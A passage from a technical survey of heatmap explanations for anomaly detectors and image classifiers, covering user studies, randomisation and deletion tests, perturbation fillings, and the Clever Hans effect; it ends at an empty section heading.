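One reply is that finding the defect makes a map useful, whether or not it explains the detector. An operator who has to repair a scratch needs to know where it is. The best evidence for this view is *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), which reports two randomised experiments with people doing their own jobs.

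In a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, within 35 minutes. All saw a photograph of a faultless board and a quality score from an anomaly detector, and 26 of them, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on sound and defective boards, was 96.3% with heatmaps and 88.6% without, a difference of 7.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). Workers with heatmaps found 93.0% of the defects, compared with 82.0% for the others, and took no longer.

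In the other experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. One group saw a classifier's score, and the other saw the score and a Grad-CAM heatmap. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with the heatmap and 79.1% without, a difference of 4.7 points (1.1 to 8.3). Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the gain came from fewer false alarms.

Senoner and colleagues think that experts compare the heatmap with what they know, and so follow the program when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Their figures support the first half of this better than the second:

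| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Workers: followed correct verdicts | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Workers: overruled wrong verdicts | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: followed correct verdicts | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: overruled wrong verdicts | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The programs were seldom wrong. According to the supplement by Senoner and colleagues, one made five errors on 200 boards and the other made five on 50 X-rays. With heatmaps, each worker therefore overruled, on average, only half a wrong verdict more and followed about ten more correct ones. Each radiologist followed about four more correct verdicts but overruled a third of a wrong verdict fewer. That last difference may be chance, but it gives no support to the idea that heatmaps help radiologists catch a program's mistakes.

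Neither experiment can show whether the heatmaps explained the detector's decisions or only pointed to the defects, because the comparison groups had no heatmap. A map from an unrelated segmentation network might have helped just as much. In the factory, the program compared each board with images of faultless ones and coloured the places that differed, so the heatmap showed workers differences they would otherwise have had to find by eye. People recruited online, who knew nothing about circuit boards, gained 6.3 points from the same heatmaps, which suggests that the maps helped by showing people where to look rather than by giving them an explanation that required expert knowledge.

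An earlier experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), gave physicians advice on eight chest X-rays, some with marks showing where the condition was visible. The marks were annotations, not the output of an attribution method, so they did not explain any model. Only physicians without special expertise in the task benefited. All the advice was correct, so the experiment cannot show how physicians would have responded to marks accompanying a wrong diagnosis.

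### Heatmaps beside wrong verdicts

If a heatmap makes people follow a program more often, it helps when the program is right. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments. Diagnostic decisions improved in 23 of 34 studies, but some of these compared clinicians alone with clinicians who had both a prediction and an explanation. In one, neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with a program whose output included heatmaps, so the gain can't be attributed to the heatmaps alone.

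There is less evidence on wrong verdicts, and it is not encouraging. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a deliberately biased model with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. The drop combines the effects of the wrong verdicts and the explanations, so it shows that the explanations failed to prevent harm but not that they caused any. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, a survey of 33 physicians by Wagner and Schlippe (2026), half trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation tested.

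A reader can only use a heatmap to catch errors if the maps beside wrong verdicts look different from those beside correct ones. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested this on two classifiers, each with 303,768 decisions about X-rays from the United States and Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the classifiers' reported findings were false alarms. The researchers measured how well the heatmap's concentration on the chest separated correct findings from false ones. At the training hospital, the AUROC was 0.484 for one classifier and 0.524 for the other, both close to chance. The classifiers' own confidence reached 0.646 and 0.660.

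For one classifier, concentration of the heatmap on the chest did separate correct findings from false ones in Vietnam (0.618), but a rule fitted at the training hospital gave it the wrong sign there and made error detection worse. This concentration is a crude stand-in for what a radiologist sees in a heatmap. But in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) found something similar using boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities. When a classifier named the wrong disease, its heatmap still tended to highlight abnormal tissue. Such a map would reassure a reader who checks whether the red area looks diseased.

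These were classifiers for named diseases, and nobody seems to have run the same test on anomaly detectors. But Chapagai and colleagues also note that when a network averages its last grid of features to compute a score, the class activation map is an exact rearrangement of that score, so it cannot be independent evidence about the score. The map from FCDD, an anomaly detector, has the same property. A faithful map shows an engineer why the detector raised the alarm, but it is wrong whenever the score is wrong.

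An unfaithful map can therefore be the better safeguard when an inspector is checking a single part. In the date-stamp factory, the segmentation network's map stays blank on a sound July part that the detector flags, and turns red on a scratched part with a March stamp that the detector passes. In both cases the disagreement warns the inspector, as long as the display states that the map comes from a different network. But an engineer who takes the map for the detector's explanation will see a red scratch beside every alarm on the June parts and wrongly conclude that the detector has learned to recognise scratches.

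## Testing a heatmap by changing the image or the model

To find out which heatmap describes their detector, the engineers in the date-stamp factory have to change the detector or the image and watch the result, because comparing both maps with the outline of the scratch can't settle it. If they replace the detector's weights with random numbers, a map that describes the detector should change. If they alter the pixels that the map marks in red, the anomaly score should change. This second check, called a perturbation test, is harder to run on an anomaly detector than on an ordinary classifier, because most ways of altering a picture make it more anomalous.

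### Replacing the weights with random numbers

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, ran two tests on the heatmaps of image classifiers. In the first, they took a network trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights with random ones, block by block from the output backwards, and drew the heatmap of the same photograph at every stage. A map that stays the same cannot help anyone find a fault in the network, because it would look the same without the fault. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

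The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients, failed. Its maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to the structure of convolutional networks. In a network with one convolutional layer and ReLU units, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which units around it are active. Inside a uniform area the same units are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The gradient changes at edges, where the brightness changes, whatever the weights are.

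In 2018, Zimmerer and colleagues made heatmaps of brain scans by using guided backpropagation to attribute the autoencoder's penalty to pixels. Guided backpropagation tends to highlight edges, including those of lesions, so the maps' agreement with lesion outlines is weak evidence about what the penalty responded to.

The result for Integrated Gradients depended on whether the map kept its positive and negative signs. With a black baseline, the method assigns zero to the black background of a handwritten digit and nonzero values to the strokes, whatever the network, so the map still shows the digit when the network is random. When the map kept its signs, its rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values, which many programs display, the correlation stayed much higher, and a viewer could easily have mistaken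 the random network's map for a real explanation.

### The objection from the choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the result depends on the task as well as the method. In a picture of a handwritten digit, for example, there is nothing but the digit to respond to. A trained network ought to rely on the strokes, and a random network also responds to them. Their heatmaps may therefore look alike even though each correctly describes its own network.

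Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which a trained and a random network should produce different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of about 50% of the digits and trained a network to tell the cut digits from the whole ones. In another, they paired two ImageNet photographs, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave visibly different maps for the trained and the random network, and the trained network's map highlighted the photograph that determined the label. The plain gradient did no better. Yona and Greenfeld agree that nobody should debug a model with a map that doesn't depend on it, but they suspect that passing the check is too weak a condition to help choose between methods.

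Their evidence consists mainly of example maps, but the objection is easy to confirm for a residual map. Suppose an untrained version of the three-pixel autoencoder outputs (0,0,0) for every image. For the damaged image (1,1,4), its map of squared errors is (1,1,16), and the trained model's map is (1,1,4). Both rank the pixels in the same order, so the residual map fails the test, even though each map adds up exactly to its own model's score (18 for the untrained model and 6 for the trained one). If the third pixel is darkened instead, giving (3,3,0), the trained model's map is again (1,1,4), but the untrained model's is (9,9,0). The order is now reversed, so the residual map passes.

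The failure on the bright defect still shows that training made no difference to where the map was red. Meissen and colleagues suspected the same of brain scans when they used the unprocessed scan as a map. However, this is a finding about the detector, not about whether the map describes it.

Anyone running this test on an anomaly detector also has to decide what to randomise. Randomising the weights of PatchCore's frozen network would test only whether the heatmap depends on the ImageNet training. To test whether it depends on what PatchCore learned about bottles, they would have to replace its memory bank with one built from another product.

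### Deletion and insertion curves

The best-known perturbation tests come from Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues, who proposed them for classifiers in 2018. The deletion test removes pixels in the order of the heatmap, reddest first, and records the probability $P$ that the model gives to its original answer. If $x_{\setminus f}$ is the image without the top fraction $f$ of its pixels, the result is the area under the curve:

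$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 P(x_{\setminus f})\,df$$

If a map is faithful, the deletion test removes the important pixels first, so the probability drops early and the area under its curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty image and puts the pixels back in the same order, so a faithful map gives a large area.

For an anomaly detector, the anomaly score takes the place of the probability. In the three-pixel model, removing a pixel could mean setting it to black, which is 0. Here are the scores of (1,1,4) as the pixels disappear one by one:

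| Order of removal | Start | One removed | Two removed | All removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged pixel first | 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 1.44 |
| Damaged pixel last | 6 | 8.67 | 10.67 | 0 | 7.44 |

The right map does better on this test. But in the second row the score rises from 6 to 8.67 when the first intact pixel turns black, because a black pixel among brighter ones is itself an anomaly. The damaged pixel passes the test only because blackening it removes a larger anomaly than it creates.

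The deletion test would probably fail on a photograph of sheet metal with a hairline scratch. A black square is far more conspicuous than the scratch it covers, so the score rises, and the test counts this against a map that marked the scratch correctly. Whether the scratch's contribution can still be recovered depends on how the map is aggregated into a score. Suppose the scratch adds 5 to the map and any black square adds 12. If the score is a sum, covering the scratch raises it by 7 and covering intact metal raises it by 12, and the difference recovers the 5. If the score is the maximum, with a highest entry of 5 on the scratch and 12 on any square, it becomes 12 in both cases, so the test can't distinguish a correct map from a wrong one.

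Insertion makes even less sense. The chipped bottle scores 6 and a black picture scores 40, so the curve starts at 40 and has to fall to 6 as the bottle appears. A large area under the curve would then mean that the normal parts of the bottle were put back late because the map ranked them low.

### What to put in place of a pixel

The obvious remedy is to replace the pixels with something normal. An autoencoder offers a candidate, namely its own reconstruction, which is (2,2,2) for the damaged image. Another is the matching part of a normal photograph, which is what *Deciding Without Pointing* used. The three-pixel model shows what each choice does to the score of 6:

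| Replacement value | Damaged pixel replaced | One intact pixel replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.67 (−89%) | 8.67 (+44%) |
| The model's reconstruction (2) | 0.67 (−89%) | 4.67 (−22%) |
| From the normal image (1,1,1) | 0 (−100%) | 6 (no change) |
| From the normal image (3,3,3) | 2.67 (−56%) | 4.67 (−22%) |

Replacing pixels with their reconstructions avoids the rise in score, but it also lowers the score when the replaced pixel is intact. The damaged pixel pulled the model's mean from 1 up to 2, so replacing an intact pixel with its reconstruction moves it towards the damaged value and lowers the score by 22%. Replacing both intact pixels lowers it by 56%, so a map that missed the damage completely would still get credit. Using the normal image (1,1,1) gives the cleanest result, but only because it shows what this part looked like before the damage. With (3,3,3), replacing the damaged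 pixel lowers the score by only 56%. Choosing a replacement raises the same problem as choosing a baseline for Integrated Gradients.

Some detectors further limit how regions of an image can be replaced. Kuturin and colleagues were testing detectors of AI-generated images, so they could not use a generative model to replace regions of their photographs. The replaced regions would have contained the traces that those detectors are built to detect.

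### A wood planer and six maps

*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, from January 2026, used replacement by reconstruction on recordings of an industrial wood planer. The researchers trained an autoencoder on 4,327 normal ten-second recordings, converted to spectrograms, which are images with time on one axis and frequency on the other. They trained a second version as a masked autoencoder, hiding 30% of each spectrogram in small squares and scoring only how well the model filled these in. The masked version was slightly worse at detecting anomalies, with an average AUROC of 0.864 over five runs, compared with 0.885 for the plain version.

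For each model they computed a map of reconstruction errors and five gradient-based maps: plain saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, GradSHAP and Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the input, and GradSHAP approximates Shapley values by averaging gradients over random baselines. Experts marked the audible faults in 46 recordings of broken, stuck or uneven boards, leaving out recordings with hard-to-hear faults.

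The faithfulness test takes the time frames where a map peaks, replaces them with the model's reconstruction and runs the model again. If $X_1$ is the original recording, $\hat X_1$ its reconstruction, $M$ a mask that is 1 on the chosen frames, and $X_2$ the altered recording, then

$$X_2 = M\,\hat X_1 + (1-M)\,X_1 \qquad FF = \max\!\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Error}(\hat X_2, X_2)}{\mathrm{Error}(\hat X_1, X_1)},\ 0\right)$$

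A score of 0.89 means the replacement removed 89% of the error. The formula sets negative results to zero, so a map whose replacements make the recording more anomalous scores the same as one whose replacements do nothing.

Grad-CAM did worst overall. The masked autoencoder's error map came first, which may owe something to the test. For an autoencoder that works like principal component analysis, we can prove that the replacement rule favours error maps. Let $r = x - \hat x$ be the residual, let $M$ be the set of replaced pixels, and let $r_M$ be equal to $r$ on those pixels and zero elsewhere. The altered image is $x_2 = x - r_M$. Write $Q$ for the matrix that turns an image into its residual, so that $r = Qx$. The residual of $x_2$ is $r - Q r_M$, and its squared length is

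$$s(x_2) = \|r\|^2 - 2\,r^T Q\, r_M + \|Q r_M\|^2$$

For this kind of model $Q$ is symmetric and leaves a residual unchanged, so the middle term is $2\sum_{i\in M} r_i^2$. The last term lies between zero and $\sum_{i\in M} r_i^2$, because $Q$ never lengthens a vector. So

$$\sum_{i\in M} r_i^2 \;\le\; s(x) - s(x_2) \;\le\; 2\sum_{i\in M} r_i^2$$

Replacing pixels lowers the score by at least their total error. An error map ranks pixels by their error, so for a given number of pixels, replacing the ones it ranks highest guarantees the largest drop. In the three-pixel model, replacing the damaged pixel, which has a squared error of 4, lowers the score by 5.33. Replacing an intact pixel, which has a squared error of 1, lowers it by 1.33.

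The planer's autoencoder is nonlinear, so the inequality need not hold there, though the tendency probably does. The error map may well deserve first place, since the score is computed from the same errors, but this test would favour it either way. Replacing the frames with sound from a normal recording would be a more independent check. Grad-CAM's poor result is easier to accept, since the rule doesn't obviously favour the other gradient maps over it.

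The masked autoencoder also got higher faithfulness scores than the plain one for every type of map. But each model supplies its own replacements, so a model that makes better ones can score higher with the same map. In a second variant of the test, the researchers replaced only one-second segments that overlapped the experts' annotations. This variant partly measures plausibility, because a map that pointed to a background hum the model relied on would have got no credit if no expert had marked the hum.

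### Removing a band of frequencies

In *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that turns a machine's sound into a list of learned features and scores their distance from those of normal recordings, without reconstructing the input. They divided the spectrogram into five bands, each 1,600 hertz wide, set one band at a time to zero and measured how much the score changed. A faithful heatmap should give the most relevance to the bands that change the score most.

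The rank correlation between relevance and change in score, averaged over 14 kinds of machine, was 0.884 for occlusion, 0.536 for Grad-CAM, 0.530 for Integrated Gradients and 0.400 for SmoothGrad. Occlusion makes its map by blanking small patches and recording how the score changes, which is nearly the same procedure as the test. Buck and colleagues acknowledge that this gives occlusion an advantage. Grad-CAM's correlation ranged from 0.922 on a toy car to −0.253 on a toy train.

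The test measured the size of the change in score but ignored its sign, which matters for an anomaly detector. Suppose zeroing a band that contains a rattle lowers the score by 3, while zeroing a band that contains the motor's ordinary hum raises it by 4, because a motor without a hum is unusual. The unsigned test ranks the hum above the rattle. The detector is sensitive to the hum, but an engineer who wants to know what set off the alarm would be looking for the rattle.

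Loudness could also explain part of the agreement. Most of the energy in these recordings is at low frequencies, where all four maps are concentrated, and zeroing a loud band changes the input more than zeroing a quiet one. A map of loudness, made without the detector, might therefore correlate quite well too, but the comparison didn't include one as a control.

Buck and colleagues also retrained and retested the detector with each band removed in turn. Without the lowest band, its average AUROC on one set of machines fell from 73.5% to 63.0%. Without the highest band, it rose to 76.8% on that set but fell from 72% to 69% on the other. Retraining avoids testing the detector on blank bands that it never saw in training. But it measures how useful a band is to a new detector, and the original may have used that band differently.

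### Wafer maps and the choice of filling

Two of the largest recent perturbation studies of heatmaps tested supervised classifiers, not anomaly detectors trained on normal images, so for anomaly heatmaps their results are useful only as warnings about the tests.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, May 2026) audits four networks that sort semiconductor wafers into nine classes by their pattern of faulty chips. The researchers paired each network with the heatmap method that seemed to suit it. For the vision transformer (ViT), they used attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the summary token. They used Grad-CAM for the other three.

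In the main test a removed pixel became zero, which on a wafer map is the value of the empty background. The same networks then went through the test with a blurred copy of the wafer as the filling. The table gives the deletion areas, where lower is more faithful:

| Network and map | Filled with zero | Filled with blur |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
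| ResNet, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

The two transformers drop from the top two places to the bottom two, even though the networks, wafers and maps are the same. Jia and colleagues explain that filling with zeros removes the local evidence entirely, while blurring may leave part of the pattern. They conclude that a faithfulness score partly measures the filling, and they want audits to report which filling they use.

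Removing pixels in random order gave an area of 0.498 for the ResNet and 0.508 for the DenseNet, so their Grad-CAM maps (0.486 and 0.544) were no better than chance. The ResNet's maps had nearly the same red blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the fault. On wafers with ring-shaped patterns, the blob overlapped part of the ring, so anyone who looked only at those wafers could have believed it marked the defect.

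Jia and colleagues repeated the test on MVTec AD, pooling all 15 categories into one task, telling defect-free products from defective ones. The rankings changed again. The ViT's map had the worst deletion area of the four (0.770) but agreed best with the defect masks (IoU 0.244). The ResNet's map had the best deletion area (0.413) and an IoU of 0.133.

RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighted by the network's output. It had done better than every other map on the wafers, with areas of 0.091 to 0.130. On MVTec AD its areas were 0.656 to 0.938, so the networks still classified images as defective long after the reddest pixels in its heatmaps were gone. One possible reason is that the filled-in area looked like damage, since a classifier trained to recognise defects may react to a blank patch much as an anomaly detector does.

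### Controls made without the detector

In July 2026, Kuturin and colleagues required a map to outperform a control before they accepted it. Their detectors are also supervised classifiers. They blurred regions of a photograph in the order given by a map and recorded the average drop in the classifier's raw output. They did the same with three controls, the central blob, the edge map and a map of random noise. On this test they accepted a map only if the 95% interval for its advantage over the random map was entirely above zero.

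They ran the test on two versions of their detector. The earlier version classified 96 of 100 locally edited photographs as real. No map beat the random one on those photographs, and only two of the thirteen maps they could measure beat it on fully generated images, which they attributed to chance. Of the 17 maps they tested on the later, better version, twelve beat the random map on edited photographs and eight did on generated images. The five that failed on edited photographs were three variants of Grad-CAM and the two other controls, the centred blob and the edge map.

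The test and most of the methods were the same, so the difference came from the detector. If a detector gives nearly the same output however the image is changed, no region can move its score much, and a test based on score changes has nothing to measure. The same problem arises when an anomaly detector misses a defect, because the heatmap then explains a score that is already low.

Attention rollout had the third-largest advantage on both kinds of image. These detectors consist of a large frozen network and a small network on top that is trained to detect AI images. Attention rollout uses only the attention weights of the frozen network, so, as Kuturin and colleagues point out, the map would not change if the trained part were randomised. It passes the deletion test but would fail a randomisation test of the trained part. It probably does well on the deletion test because the trained part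 gets all its input from the frozen network, so blurring whatever the frozen network attends to disturbs almost any decision based on its output. A map can therefore pass a deletion test without containing any information about how the detector used the features to reach its decision.

Occlusion also uses blur to make its map, which gives it the same advantage here as in the frequency-band test. On the earlier detector, Kuturin and colleagues tried filling regions with the average colour instead of blurring them. This turned the apparent disadvantage of their region-based maps into an apparent advantage, though neither result was distinguishable from zero. They did not repeat this check on the better detector, so its twelve successes have been shown only for blur.

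A random map scatters its pixels over the image, while a heatmap marks compact areas, so a comparison between them must at least remove the same amount of the image. *endoExplain* (2026), a protocol for auditing classifiers of colonoscopy images, removes the 20% of pixels that a map ranks highest and compares the effect with that of 20 random deletions of the same size in each image. It treats the result as one piece of evidence alongside the map's agreement with the lesion, because filling an area with the average colour can create edges that were absent from the classifier's training images.

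### Leaving a patch out altogether

Vision transformers allow a patch to disappear without a filling. The program blocks the patch in the attention calculation, so that no other token can read from it. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared this with three fillings on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. This is another supervised classifier, and a moderate one, with an accuracy of 0.57 on 116 test scans. The deletion areas for two of its maps, and for patches removed in random order, were:

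| What replaced the patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, beyond the range of the scans | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 |
| White, beyond the range of the scans | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 |
| The scan's own darkest value | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 |
| Nothing (blocked in the attention) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 |

The areas for Grad-CAM hardly change from row to row, but those for the random order do. Black patches of an impossible intensity sharply reduce the classifier's confidence wherever they land, so even a good map can barely do better than chance. When the patches are dropped instead, random removal does less harm and the difference between the maps and chance becomes clear. Poolpol and colleagues recommend dropping patches when testing transformers.

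Removing blocked patches from the input would suit some anomaly detectors better than others. In a detector with a memory bank of DINOv2 tokens, a blocked patch has no vector to compare with the bank, so the program could leave it out of the map. But the bank holds tokens from complete images, so the remaining tokens' distances might grow just because part of the image is missing.

Poolpol and colleagues also warn against comparing maps that describe different outputs. Grad-CAM's area was 0.336 when it explained one class and 0.475 when they averaged its maps over all three classes, not far from the 0.512 of random removal. Anomaly detectors have no classes, but many combine several numbers into the score that sets off the alarm. A gradient map of one of those numbers could describe that number correctly and still do badly in a test that measures the combined score.

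### Reading a pass and a failure

When a map beats a random one of the same area, changing the red region affects the score more than changing other regions does, for that detector and filling. A pale region may still matter nearly as much, or the order of the reds may be meaningless. Testing the order requires changing regions separately and comparing the effects.

A failure is harder to interpret, because a bad map is only one possible cause. The detector's score may be so low, or so insensitive, that no edit changes it. The filling may be more anomalous than the defect it replaces. With maximum aggregation, a part with two defects keeps nearly the same score when either one is removed, so a map that correctly marks one defect fails the test. An engineer can check for some of these causes first. If replacing the whole image with a normal photograph doesn't lower the score, testing part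 of the image is pointless. If the score falls only when both red regions are changed together, the problem is that the test changes one region at a time.

The factory with the date stamps can run a fairly good test using a photograph of a scratched June part that set off the alarm and an aligned photograph of an undamaged March part. The engineers paste the March stamp over the June stamp and compute the score, then undo this, paste intact metal over the scratch and compute the score again. They do the same with several other areas of matching size to measure how much the pasting itself changes the score, and repeat everything with a second March part. If only the March stamp stops the alarm, the detector relies on the date. In that case, the heatmap that was red on the stamp would have been a better guide to where to paste first than the one that was red on the scratch.

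## Detectors that are right for the wrong reasons

The detector that caught scratched parts by their June date stamps was right for a reason unrelated to scratches. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the unintended gestures of the people around him. In classifiers, the effect usually comes from features that happen to accompany a label in the training data. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review, lists examples such as image classifiers that rely on background textures and medical classifiers that rely on hospital identifiers.

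A detector trained only on normal images has no labels, but it can still go wrong in two ways. The training images may share an incidental feature, such as a March date stamp, which the detector then treats as normal. The detector's design also determines which deviations count most, and these may not be the ones that matter to an inspector. Ordinary tests can miss both faults because the test images usually come from the same camera and preparation as the training images.

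### Detection accuracy minus agreement with the mask

In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues looked for the effect in one detector from each of the three families they distinguish: a density model that works directly on pixels, an autoencoder, and a deep one-class model that uses features from VGG-16, a CNN trained on photographs. They tested them on MVTec AD and on MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as stripes, fog and blur.

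They computed a heatmap for each score by relevance propagation, set its negative values to zero, and compared it with the mask. For a map $R$ and a mask $M$, the cosine similarity is 1 if the two are proportional and 0 if they do not overlap:

$$\cos(R,M) = \frac{\sum_i R_i M_i}{\|R\|\,\|M\|}$$

The Clever Hans score is the detector's AUROC minus this similarity. On a scale of 100, a high score means that the detector separates defective images from sound ones well but its heatmap hardly agrees with the masks. These are some of the highest scores on MVTec AD, with the similarity that each implies:

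| Detector | Category | AUROC | Similarity to the mask | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density model | Wood | 94.7 | 32.1 | 62.6 |
| Density model | Zipper | 61.4 | 7.7 | 53.7 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 25.9 | 69.1 |
| Autoencoder | Grid | 74.6 | 8.2 | 66.4 |
| Deep one-class | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 20.4 | 76.0 |
| Deep one-class | Screw | 86.9 | 11.6 | 75.3 |

The heatmaps illustrate the low similarities. On a piece of wood with small holes, the density model's map mostly marked the stripes of the grain. On a bottle with a large contamination in the middle, the autoencoder's map marked fine details near the rim. On an open zipper, the deep model's map marked the border between the fabric and the white background.

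### Why each design goes wrong

Kauffmann and colleagues blame the structure of the detectors more than the data. Their argument for the density model starts from the fact that, in spaces with very many dimensions, the distances between pairs of points tend to become nearly equal. Let $h_j$ be the squared distance from the image to training image $j$, and $\bar d$ the average of these distances. The density model's score is then

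$$s = \bar d - \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\gamma(h_j-\bar d)}$$

If all the distances are close to $\bar d$, every exponential is close to 1 and the sum is close to $N$. The average distance equals $\|x-\bar x\|^2$ plus a constant, where $\bar x$ is the mean of the training images, so

$$s \approx \|x-\bar x\|^2 + \text{constant}$$

The model was supposed to compare the image with its most similar training images, but it ends up comparing it with their average. Suppose a plank is a row of four pixels, three of brightness 1 and one dark stripe of brightness 0, which is equally likely to be in any position. The average plank is then (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75). If a hole darkens the third pixel of the plank (0,1,1,1) to 0.4, the map of squared differences from the average is (0.56, 0.06, 0.12, 0.06). The stripe contributes 69% of the score and the hole 15%, although every sound plank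 also has a stripe. A comparison with the plank (0,1,1,1) would have marked only the hole.

The autoencoder fails when its reconstruction is very different from any normal image, because the difference between the input and the reconstruction then has little to do with what is abnormal. On the bottle, the network could copy the contamination more easily than the harmless details near the rim.

The deep model uses features from a network built for another task. Such networks are designed to ignore some kinds of variation, and a defect may consist of that variation. When a corrupted digit had a white stripe reaching the edge of the picture, the deep model's map was zero along the outer border.

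Kauffmann and colleagues also averaged the three detectors' scores after putting them on a common scale. The combined detector had a lower average AUROC than the deep model, but also a lower Clever Hans score, and they ranked it first overall. They expected it to generalise better because its maps overlapped the defects more often. However, part of the fall in the Clever Hans score comes from the lower AUROC, which reduces the score as if the detector had become more honest.

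### Other reasons for a mismatch

A map can disagree with a mask for three reasons other than a wrong strategy. The explanation method may be unfaithful, the mask may leave out a legitimate sign of the defect, or the numbers being compared may measure different things.

The possibility that the explanation method is unfaithful is most serious for the deep model, which has the highest scores in the table. Its maps are made by passing relevance back through all the layers of VGG-16, using rules with adjustable constants. Kauffmann and colleagues did not test the maps by altering the marked pixels. If they had replaced the toothbrush's damaged bristles with intact ones and the score had stayed high, we would know that the detector relied on something else. The maps are safer for the density model and the autoencoder because they consist of the squared differences that make up the score. But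 a damaged pixel can cause errors on intact ones, as it did in the three-pixel autoencoder, so even an exact division of the score may highlight pixels that are not the cause.

The attention map from Clef-flash's head marked defects worse than chance, although the model's decisions did depend on the defects. Anyone who had compared only the map and the mask would have wrongly concluded that the model ignored them.

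The mask itself can cause a low similarity, because it records the full extent of the damage, while a detector may need only part of it or something beside it. Suppose a mask covers 400 pixels of a stain, and the map is equally red on 40 pixels along the stain's edge and zero elsewhere. The similarity is $40/\sqrt{40 \times 400}$, or 0.32, although every red pixel lies on the defect. With an AUROC of 95, this detector would get a Clever Hans score of 63, higher than that of the density model on wood. On a corrupted digit whose inside had turned from white to black, the autoencoder's map marked only the outline, which is incomplete but still a relevant feature.

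The subtraction is also a problem because its two terms have different baselines. Chance is an AUROC of 50, but no overlap is a similarity of 0, so a detector that guesses at random and has a map that misses the defect entirely scores 50. The density model on the zipper scored 53.7, although its AUROC of 61.4 was only a little above chance. A map that gives every pixel the same value has a similarity of $\sqrt f$ with a mask that covers a fraction $f$ of the image. For a defect covering 4% of the image, this is 0.20, about the same as the toothbrush result.

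Some normal details, like the rim of a bottle, cause a subtler problem because they add to the score of every image. The AUROC depends on the differences between the scores of sound and defective images, but the map divides up the whole score of one image. In the plank example, a sound plank scores 0.75 and the plank with the hole scores 0.81. The stripe supplies most of both scores, but the hole accounts for the 0.06 difference. The map faithfully assigns most of the score to the stripe, so it disagrees with the mask, even though the detector raises the alarm because of the hole. The small difference is still a warning, because a second stripe would easily add more than 0.06 to a sound plank's score.

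A high Clever Hans score is a good reason to investigate a detector, but it does not prove that the detector uses the wrong features.

### Horses, watermarks and fences

Liznerski and colleagues tested FCDD for the effect on images already known to cause it. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) had shown that a classifier trained on the PASCAL VOC photographs recognised horses by a watermark and failed when it was missing. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection have this watermark, in the lower left corner.

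Liznerski and colleagues trained FCDD with horses as the anomalies and ImageNet photographs as the normal images. If the detector had learned what a horse looks like, its heatmaps would be red on the horses. In several pictures they were red on a watermark and pale elsewhere. In others they were red on bars, grids and fences, because many of the photographs show horses jumping over bars or standing in enclosures.

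This experiment avoids most of the ambiguity. FCDD's score is the sum of its map, so there is no separate explanation method to distrust. A watermark is clearly not part of a horse, so the finding doesn't require a precise mask, and it doesn't depend on subtracting one measure from another. But Liznerski and colleagues showed example pictures without counting how often the watermark dominated, and they did not remove it to see whether the score fell below a threshold. If the receptive fields are small, an engineer could use the bound on what a region can contribute to calculate this for single images.

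The experiment is also closer to ordinary classification than to usual anomaly detection, because training included pictures labelled as anomalous and the watermark appeared with that label, as it had for the classifier. Liznerski and colleagues suggest cleaning or extending the training data, which suits this case but would not stop a density model from comparing every plank with the average plank.

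### A prediction about resizing

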